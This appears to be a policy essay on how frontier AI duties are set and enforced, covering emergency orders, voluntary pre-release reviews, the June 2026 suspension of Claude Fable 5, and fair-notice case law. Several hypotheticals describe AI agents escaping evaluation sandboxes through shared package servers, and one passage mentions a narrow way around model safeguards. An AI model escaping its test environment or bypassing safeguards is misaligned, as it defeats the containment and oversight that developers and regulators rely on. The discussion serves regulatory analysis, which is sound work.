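Suppose the Secretary takes the broad view and issues a provisional order on 1 March. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the Secretary would first have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The order would lapse on 15 April, about two weeks before the new safeguards were ready. To keep the model off the market until then, the Secretary would need a written finding and a final order. The final order could last until 14 July and be renewed only with a new finding.

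Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, so the developer would learn exactly what to do, but only once the order arrived. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for the bill's other duties, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

**Anthropic's draft would not stop the release.** The danger is a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in harm, but nothing suggests that it is imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce officials would have to persuade a judge to suspend a model, even after finding an imminent risk. The developer could therefore be fairly confident of its right to release the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker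 than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The two company proposals give the developer the most certainty because neither would make it wait to release a model. Congress could add a power to delay releases that is more limited than an emergency order. For example, it could let the reviewer delay a release once, for up to 60 days, if the model exceeds a published risk limit and the developer could bring it under the limit in that time. The developer would know the limit and the longest possible delay before submitting a model.

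The AI Kill Switch Act, planned by Representative Ted Lieu, would not help with this model either. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The hospital's network would already be down by then.

### Whether officials or a judge should act first

When a danger is imminent, the FRONTIER Act lets an official stop the model and a court review the decision afterwards. Anthropic would have the court decide first.

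Suppose officials think a model has a 1% chance each day of causing $5 billion of damage. A judge needs five days to decide, and each day of suspension costs the developer and its customers $10 million. Suspending the model for those five days costs $50 million and, if the officials are right, prevents about $250 million of expected harm. An immediate order is worthwhile on average as long as officials are right more than one time in five.

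That is a low bar, but a judge helps protect against officials who act for political reasons or never explain themselves. ARI's blueprint combines fast action by an official with review by a court. A senior official could stop development, internal use or release at once, and could recall a model already in service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

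Congress would also want to know how often officials are right. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would receive every order and, twice a year, a report on how the power is used.

### The White House's voluntary reviews

While Congress debated these designs, the Trump administration was building a review process. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release.

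TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* notes that the order states it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but notes that it is the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans, who said that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the standards were still secret. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that it took place. Sam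 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

Developers that attended the briefing know what the reviewers want, but the organisers largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology has asked for the same.

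The government has a good reason to keep some of the review secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and criminals might learn from them. But it could publish the subjects, the procedure and the pass mark, so that developers know how well their models must perform, and keep the questions secret, as examination boards do.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

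Ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licensing power, the government took a frontier model off the market.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of users. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

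National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned from 1 July.

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them look weak. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) gives the fullest account. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials orally described one limited way around the safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same, and that no developer could make safeguards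 that nobody would ever bypass. It said that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

That may overstate the government's position, because nobody outside knows what the standard was. But the episode is strong evidence that testing settles little without agreed criteria. Anthropic says it spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government and others before release. Apparently none of that work established whether a narrow weakness would justify withdrawing the model, or whether it mattered that a competitor's model had the same ability. The government could have answered both questions in a single published page.

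Neither bill would clearly prevent a repeat of the June directive. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who used export controls could say they were acting on other grounds. Anthropic's draft goes further and bars every other federal agency from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. That ban might not cover the June directive, which formally only restricted who could use the models. Anthropic switched them off because of that restriction.

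### Whether the administration regularly prevents releases

ARI gave no examples to support its claim that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on "unspecified criteria".

The June letter and the secret framework support the words "unspecified criteria" well, but the rest of the claim is harder to confirm. The best-documented case is the withdrawal of two models that Anthropic had already released, and one withdrawal doesn't establish a regular practice. The executive order gives officials no power to refuse a release.

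But the secrecy also makes ARI's claim hard to disprove. A developer might postpone a model after a private conversation with officials, and neither side would have to disclose it. After June, any developer would also know that the government could use export controls against a model whose release it had advised against, which could make a legally voluntary review very difficult to refuse. The government could settle the matter by publishing how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and how many developers changed their plans as a result.

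### Staff, deadlines and internal use

The strongest argument for release review is that the decision is based on evidence about the specific model. The reviewer can use the newest methods for drawing out the model's abilities without needing a rule that anticipates those methods. Review is therefore better suited than a fixed list of measures to the subjects on which experts agree least, such as alignment.

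Reviewing each model before release also makes the clarity of the duty depend on the reviewer's competence. CAISI already has little money, and its work would grow with every new model and major update. OpenAI proposes giving CAISI more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers, and adding new responsibilities only as it becomes able to handle them. Developers could pay for the reviews through compulsory fees, as drug companies have done at the FDA since 1992.

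More staff would not remove the pressure of a deadline. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers under time pressure may approve products they would otherwise have examined further. A short extension, with written reasons, would be safer than a rushed approval. A regulator can check for this problem by comparing later incidents involving models it approved early with those involving models it approved just before the deadline.

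A review before release can also miss the most dangerous period, as it would have with the prototype in the July attack on Hugging Face. Blocking a release might make the problem worse, because the developer could keep using the model for its own research, out of public view. OpenAI's blueprint covers internal use through periodic assessments by outside bodies, separate from the CAISI evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use and would let the Secretary restrict that use, but the model would already be running by then.

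Congress could instead require the review before a developer first lets a model work as an agent on computers connected to the outside world, whether or not it plans to sell the model. Unlike a review before training, this would give the reviewer a finished model to test, and the reviewer could examine the test environment at the same time. The requirement would burden research, since developers try many models that they never release. A quick screening test could limit the full review to models with serious hacking ability, as long as the developer ran that test on a machine with no route to the internet, even through a package server.

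## Giving fair notice, revising duties and surviving a court challenge

A developer can challenge a fine in court however the regulator specified the duty. In the United States, one ground is that the developer could not have known at the time what the law required. This defense rests on the principle of fair notice, which comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process and applies to civil fines as well as criminal convictions.

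### Broadcasters that had followed the guidance

In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, published guidance saying that a broadcast was less likely to be found indecent if the offending reference was fleeting. Over the next two years, guests swore during two awards shows on Fox, and an ABC police drama showed an actress's nude buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004 the FCC announced, in a case about another broadcaster, that a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to the earlier programmes and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in all.

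The U.S. Supreme Court set the orders aside in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). The government relied on a 1960 statement that televised nudity might raise a legal question, but the Court found the statement too isolated and ambiguous to support such a large fine. The FCC had also once described 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief" and taken no action.

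Fox had received no fine, and the FCC promised not to hold the broadcasts against it. The Court still ruled for Fox because the statute let the FCC consider past offences when setting later fines, and because the findings could damage Fox's reputation. A regulator therefore cannot make up for a lack of notice by promising leniency.

The case involved speech, which US courts protect more strictly, but the Supreme Court wrote that such an abrupt change would have been unfair on any subject. The FCC could still change its policy for future broadcasts.

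Suppose a regulator's guidance accepts shared package servers in cyber evaluations, and a developer's agents escape through one in March 2029. In June the regulator announces that shared servers were never adequate. It could apply that reading to later evaluations, but a court would probably overturn a fine for the March escape.

### How the FTC defined "reasonable" security

The FCC had abandoned fairly clear guidance, but a regulator may also enforce a loose term it has never fully explained, as the FTC did with computer security. The FTC Act bans "unfair" business practices, and from 2005 the commission used that ban against companies it thought had protected customers' data badly. Nearly all settled, so courts rarely reviewed the FTC's view of what security was reasonable.

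According to the FTC, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. Wyndham fought the FTC's case, arguing that the agency had never specified which security practices it required. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue.

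The court explained that the notice a company can demand depends on who interprets the law. If a court interprets the statute for itself, the company has fair notice as long as it can foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful. If the court defers to an agency's interpretation, the company is entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", because agencies are harder to predict than courts and may change their interpretations for political reasons. Wyndham had insisted that no FTC interpretation deserved deference, so it was entitled only to the lower level of notice.

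The statute requires companies to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the benefits of what they do. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but wrote that "a company is not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls". Wyndham's case was not close if the FTC's allegations were true. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network, left some factory passwords unchanged, and failed to watch for software that the hackers had already used against it.

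The Third Circuit also considered how useful the FTC's publications had been:

- A 2007 guide for businesses recommended several of the missing precautions. It bound nobody, but could have warned Wyndham that its security was too weak.
- Earlier complaints against other companies helped too, and one closely matched the complaint against Wyndham.
- The settlements were of little use, because the companies had admitted nothing and the orders covered only their future conduct.

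The judges admitted that it might be unfair to expect a company in 2008 to have read FTC complaints and settlements. The FTC's lawyer could not name a time when the agency had told the public to look there for guidance. An AI regulator can avoid this problem by keeping a list of the documents it expects developers to follow.

Wyndham settled in December 2015 without paying a fine, so no court decided whether its security was actually unfair.

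### An order that was too vague

LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, exposed data on about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program on an employee's computer. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case, but the commissioners reversed that decision. Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC* records their reasoning that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely. A regulator concerned with catastrophic AI risk would need a similar argument.

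The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) did not rule on it. The court assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly and struck down the FTC's order for another reason. The two sides had discussed that reason in only six pages of their combined briefs, according to Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018).

The FTC's order required LabMD to assess its risks and adopt "reasonable safeguards" to control them, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court's complaint that the order "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished". A company that disobeys such an order faces penalties, so it has to know exactly what to do. Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* quotes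 the ruling that the prohibitions in an order "must be stated with clarity and precision".

The two decisions are compatible. A statute can require "adequate isolation" if it also makes clear what a developer has to weigh, but an order to one developer should set specific requirements, such as separate credentials for each agent by 1 May. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, the FTC's consumer protection director, announced that the agency's security orders had become more specific, partly because of the LabMD ruling.

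The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require emergency orders to describe the risky conduct "with reasonable particularity" and list the restrictions, which should be specific enough to give fair notice. But a developer that found an order unclear would have to challenge it quickly, because it could not dispute a final order's validity later if the attorney general sued it for disobeying.

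### Making rules or deciding cases

An agency that can both write rules and decide cases may usually choose which to use. The main authority is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganising under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision. No rule prohibited the purchases, but the SEC refused to let the managers convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders.

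The Supreme Court upheld the refusal. It wanted agencies to write rules for the future where they could, but accepted that some problems are too unexpected, specialised or varied for a general rule. An agency could apply a new principle to past conduct if the reasons for doing so outweighed the unfairness. Because the managers lost a profit but paid no fine, an AI developer that was fined would have a stronger fair notice defence.

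Clarifying duties case by case suits an agency that handles many cases. The FTC had thousands of companies to choose from, and the Third Circuit noted that the FTC usually has to follow more burdensome rulemaking procedures than other agencies. A frontier AI regulator might supervise only ten companies. If one case a year reached a reasoned decision, and each decision settled one point of law, settling ten points would take a decade. The regulator should therefore rely mainly on rules and save individual decisions for situations it did not expect.

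Some authorities can't choose between writing rules and punishing violations because they lack one of those powers. California's attorney general can sue over a framework but can't write rules about its contents, while the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could write rules but not impose fines.

### Whether the agency's reading stands

For 40 years, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute even if they would have interpreted it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if it is consistent and well reasoned. A legislature can also give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. The court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and had good reasons.

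The FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" reportable but does not define it. The Under Secretary might issue guidance that the phrase includes any agent that reaches a system outside its test environment, while a developer might think it means only that nobody can shut the model down. A court would choose the better reading itself, and if it agreed with the developer, the guidance would lose most of its value. Congress could prevent this by adding "as the Under Secretary defines it by regulation" to the Act.

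The bill's minimum requirements for frameworks would be easier to defend in court, because Congress would expressly tell the Under Secretary to set them. The Under Secretary would still have to publish the evidence, answer important comments and explain the final choice, since a court can set aside a rule that lacks a reasonable explanation.

*Loper Bright* may also weaken the fair notice defence. The stricter test in *Wyndham* applied where courts deferred to agencies. If courts now interpret most statutes themselves, the lenient test will apply more often. A developer would have a more independent judge but might be entitled to less warning. Courts still sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, so the stricter test should continue to apply in those cases.

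A rule that survives its first challenge may face others. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for challenging a federal rule runs from the date the rule injures the challenger, not the date it was published. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule issued in 2028, unless Congress set a shorter limit.

### Whether the agency's fine stands

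The SEC ordered a hedge fund manager and his firm to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury trial, because the claim resembled a common-law claim and the penalty was meant to punish.

The decision left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed fines without a jury for breaches of detailed workplace safety rules. A fine for failing to take reasonable care resembles an ordinary negligence claim, whereas a fine for sharing credentials between agents looks more like one for breaking a workplace rule. Specific rules might therefore make it easier to defend fines that an agency imposes itself, although no court appears to have considered this for AI.

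The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because the attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue for penalties in court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, and the judge would set the penalty. Jurors would have to decide what was adequate if the rule required "adequate isolation", but only whether each agent had its own credentials if the rule required separate ones.

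### Relying on guidance that the regulator later withdraws

US agencies can usually withdraw guidance without first asking for public comment. Whether a developer can still rely on withdrawn guidance depends on when the developer acted and who brings the case.

Suppose guidance published in January 2028 accepts shared package servers if staff install security updates daily. A developer follows it exactly. The regulator withdraws the guidance on 1 June 2029.

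| Case against the developer | How much the old guidance helps |
|---|---|
| The government seeks a fine for an escape in March 2029 | A lot, because the guidance approved this arrangement at the time |
| The government seeks a fine for an escape in December 2029 | Very little, because the developer had six months to change its server |
| A state attorney general enforces a separate state law over the March escape | Some, as evidence of good faith, but the federal regulator cannot interpret state law for the state |
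| A hospital sues for negligence over the March escape | Some, as evidence of reasonable care |
| The hospital sues, but a statute protects developers that relied on the guidance | It defeats the claim |

The case for protection in the first row is strong even in criminal law. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a chemical company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river could try to show that the government's regulations had misled it. Courts are much less willing to protect a company that relied on an official's oral assurance.

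The hospital had no part in writing the guidance and never agreed to give up its claim. A court must also decide for itself what reasonable care required. The same difficulty arises when private parties sue under the statute that the agency interprets. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), drug company sales staff sued for overtime pay, and the Labor Department supported them with a new interpretation. The Supreme Court refused to defer to that interpretation because the industry had treated these workers as exempt for decades without objection from the department. *Supreme Court Reiterates That Federal Agencies Must Give Fair Notice Prior to Enforcing Regulations*, by the law firm Wiley, discusses the case alongside *Fox*.

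*Christopher* protected a company from a new interpretation but did not make an old one binding on private claimants. Congress went further for employers in 1947, giving them a complete defence to unpaid-wage claims if they relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the department's wages division. The defence holds even if the department later withdraws the interpretation or a court rejects it. A similar clause for AI would give developers far more certainty than guidance alone, but it would prevent injured people from recovering damages from a developer that had relied on the regulator's mistaken interpretation. A legislature could limit the clause to detailed written answers and end the protection when the developer learns of a specific danger.

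The FRONTIER Act already has something close to this for IVOs. An IVO that follows the Act and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, the only basis for suing it over a catastrophe. The bill gives developers no such protection.

### Legitimate expectations in the European Union

EU law protects legitimate expectations, which means an authority may have to honour an assurance that someone reasonably relied on. The assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and come from an authorised source. It must also comply with the law, so an official's promise to ignore a legal duty is not protected.

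A developer would struggle to meet this test by citing friendly conversations with the AI Office. The code of practice gives no unconditional assurance either, because it states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A written statement that a particular sandbox satisfies Article 55 would be much stronger if the Commission knew all the important facts.

In *Schenker* (2013), companies relied on a law firm's advice and a national competition authority's decision that their agreement was lawful. The EU's Court of Justice held that neither protected them from a fine for breaking EU competition law. An AI developer that wants to know whether its conduct is lawful should therefore ask the Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, rather than a national regulator.

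Published guidelines give some protection because the Commission must treat companies equally and explain any departure from its own policy. The Commission can still change that policy, though. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the court let it use new guidelines to calculate fines for an older cartel, since companies should have foreseen that fines might rise. That case was about the size of fines for conduct that companies already knew was illegal. A developer would have a better argument if the Commission punished conduct that its guidelines had expressly allowed.

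EU judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines bind neither these judges nor national courts hearing claims for damages.

### How to revise a duty

Rules become outdated unless a regulator revises them, but a regulator that revises them without warning may lose in court. A legislature can avoid both problems by setting a procedure for revision in advance.

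| | FRONTIER Act: framework rules | FRONTIER Act: size and compute thresholds | ARI's blueprint | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | At least yearly | At least every two years | On a fixed cycle of unstated length | The AI Act sets no interval; the AI Office encourages revision "as appropriate" |
| Direction | Stricter or looser | Upwards only, which covers fewer developers | The margin of safety never falls | Stricter or looser |
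| Notice before a change applies | None in the bill; usually 30 days under general law | At least 180 days | Not stated | None fixed in the AI Act |
| Past conduct | Not mentioned | The new threshold affects only later obligations | Not mentioned | General principles of EU law apply |
| Expiry | None | None | Nine years, unless Congress renews the scheme | None |

A fixed review date ensures that somebody looks at the rules, but they may need to change sooner. Under the FRONTIER Act, when an IVO reports that an earlier finding about a developer no longer holds, the developer has 21 days to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion. But nothing requires the Under Secretary to reconsider the rules for everyone else. The bill allows an early revision, and Congress could make one more likely by requiring a decision on whether the rules need to change within 30 days of a serious incident.

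ARI would give the regulator more regular evidence by having developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research. Developers would also report any material change within four business days. ARI worries that such automation could let AI advance too quickly for any fixed review cycle to keep up.

The time developers need to adapt to a new duty depends on the work involved. A developer may be able to issue separate credentials in a few weeks, but need a year to build a new secure facility. The FRONTIER Act guarantees long notice of threshold changes, which can only release developers from duties. It should instead guarantee long notice of new safety requirements.

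The agency should also explain what it is changing. The U.S. Supreme Court normally requires an agency to acknowledge a change in position and give good reasons for it, but not to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

**Past conduct.** Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), a US agency can't issue a retroactive rule unless Congress expressly allows it. Projects already under way when a rule takes effect are harder to deal with. Suppose a rule requiring live monitoring is published on 1 March 2029 and takes effect 180 days later, on 28 August, while a developer is running a cyber evaluation from 1 August to 10 September. The agency could require monitoring from 28 August or exempt evaluations already under way. It should specify which in the rule itself, so that the parties don't have to dispute the question after an escape on, say, 5 September.

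A hospital could use the new rule even earlier. If the agents escaped on 5 August, the government could not fine the developer for breaking a rule that had not taken effect. But the hospital could still show a jury that the regulator had recommended live monitoring in March and argue that a careful developer would have started then.

**Ratchets and expiry dates.** ARI's floor is a ratchet, so it can rise but not fall. Similarly, the regulator could add risk areas to ARI's list but not remove any. A ratchet stops companies from lobbying to weaken the rules gradually. Congress would decide after nine years whether to renew the scheme, and ARI would have reviewers examine each part beforehand to inform that decision.

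The expiry date creates a risk that even the good rules will disappear if Congress fails to act. Developers might put off expensive improvements in the last year or two before expiry. They could not escape penalties for earlier breaches just by waiting, since US law normally preserves those penalties when a temporary statute expires.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, the Commission can both raise and lower its compute threshold to keep up with technical progress, although the European Parliament and the member states can object.

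### How far AI can move between reviews

In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two years.

The delay includes both the time between reviews and the notice developers need of the new rule. The figures below treat 180 days as six months and include a slower rate for comparison.

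| Delay | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months: ARI's quarterly reports | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months: yearly review | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months: yearly review and 180 days' notice | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months: review every two years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 30 months: review every two years and 180 days' notice | 181 times | 20 times |

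If task length doubled every four months over ARI's nine years, it would grow about 134 million times, and a two-hour task would become one that takes a person about 30,000 years of nonstop work. Nobody should plan a law around such a figure, and even the two-year figure assumes that the trend will hold.

Safety duties do not have to become eight times stricter every year to match these numbers, because task length does not measure danger. A model that can work on a spreadsheet for longer may be no better at breaking out of a sandbox, and success on test tasks may not carry over to real networks. Some requirements also stay useful however capable models become. For example, each agent should have its own credentials whether it can complete two-hour tasks or 16-hour ones.

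Anything that depends on a measured level of ability goes out of date quickly. Suppose a regulator publishes a set of hacking tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 16 hours, when the best model can complete tasks that take an expert two hours. After three doublings, in one year, the best model can complete the longest tasks. The regulator can no longer tell a strong model from a much stronger one, just as its first yearly review begins.

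A trigger based on a model's abilities lasts longer than one based on compute. If the rule requires live monitoring for any model that can complete an eight-hour hacking task, the best model would reach that level after eight months, and the duty would then apply to it without an amendment. An exemption for models below a compute threshold would still cover them however capable they became.

A regulator can therefore put the aim and the trigger in the rule and keep the test tasks in a separate document that it updates more often. Frequent updates make fair notice harder, because a developer planning a six-month project needs to know which test will apply at the end. The regulator could fix the test at the start of the project, but the length of tasks that models can complete might grow 2.8 times by the end. Or it could change the tasks during the project but keep the pass mark and subjects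 the same.

### A checklist for judging whether a duty has been settled

A duty can be clear in one respect and unsettled in another. The table uses eight questions to compare a clear duty in the EU code with the isolation of AI agents under EU law and under the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Question | EU code: report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days | EU law: isolate agents during tests | FRONTIER Act: isolate agents during tests |
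|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company tell whether the duty covers its activity? | Mostly | Not before release; officials and legislators disagree | Yes, if it knows the model's training compute and its own finances |
| Would two competent inspectors reach the same verdict? | Usually, though "serious" needs judgement | Often not | Not until the Under Secretary specifies measures |
| Does the developer know what evidence to keep? | Yes | Only in general terms | Not until the rules specify it |
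| Did the final text appear early enough to act on? | Only 23 days before the duty, but over a year before enforcement | No detailed text exists | Only if the rules are on time |
| Can the regulator lawfully settle this point, with a penalty for breach? | Yes, though following the code is not conclusive | Probably, if the Act covers testing | It can make the rule, but the penalty clause does not clearly cover it |
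| Does one authority's answer bind the others that can enforce the duty? | Only the Commission enforces it | Only the Commission enforces it | No; federal and state attorneys general could disagree |
| Does compliance protect the developer from private claims? | No | No | No |
| Does the law fix how much warning developers get before a change? | No | No | Not for framework rules |

An engineer can usually begin work once the first four answers are yes, but the company's lawyers need the other four to estimate what could still go wrong. A "no" on private claims may be deliberate, to protect injured people, but the law should make that explicit so developers do not mistake a regulator's approval for immunity.

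The question about inspectors is the easiest to test. A regulator could describe ten imaginary sandboxes, give the draft rule to several inspectors and engineers, and have each decide separately which sandboxes comply. Wherever they disagree, the regulator can rewrite the rule before a developer has to argue about it in court.
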